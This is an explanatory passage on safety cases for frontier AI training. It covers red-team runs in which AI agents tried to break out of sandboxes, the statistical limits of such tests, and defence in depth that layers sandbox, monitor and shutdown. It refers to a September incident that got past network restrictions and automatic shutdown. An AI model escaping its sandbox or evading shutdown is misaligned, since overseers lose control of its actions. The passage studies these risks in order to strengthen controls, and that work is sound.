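The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of where they are now.

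A safety case of this kind has no δ. It can cover dangers for which nobody has a safety function, but its strength depends on the evidence. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Such tests make a sandbox safer, but they can't show that it is safe to a high standard. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, and a training run may give agents far more than 300 opportunities to escape.

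Developers can add more layers, so that a monitor or a shutdown catches what the sandbox lets through. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls this defence in depth. If a sandbox and a shutdown each fail 1% of the time and independently, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If the same fault disables both, both fail once in 100 cases. Neither the network restrictions nor the automatic shutdown stopped the September incident, so a safety case that multiplies the failure rates of its layers would also need evidence that they fail independently.
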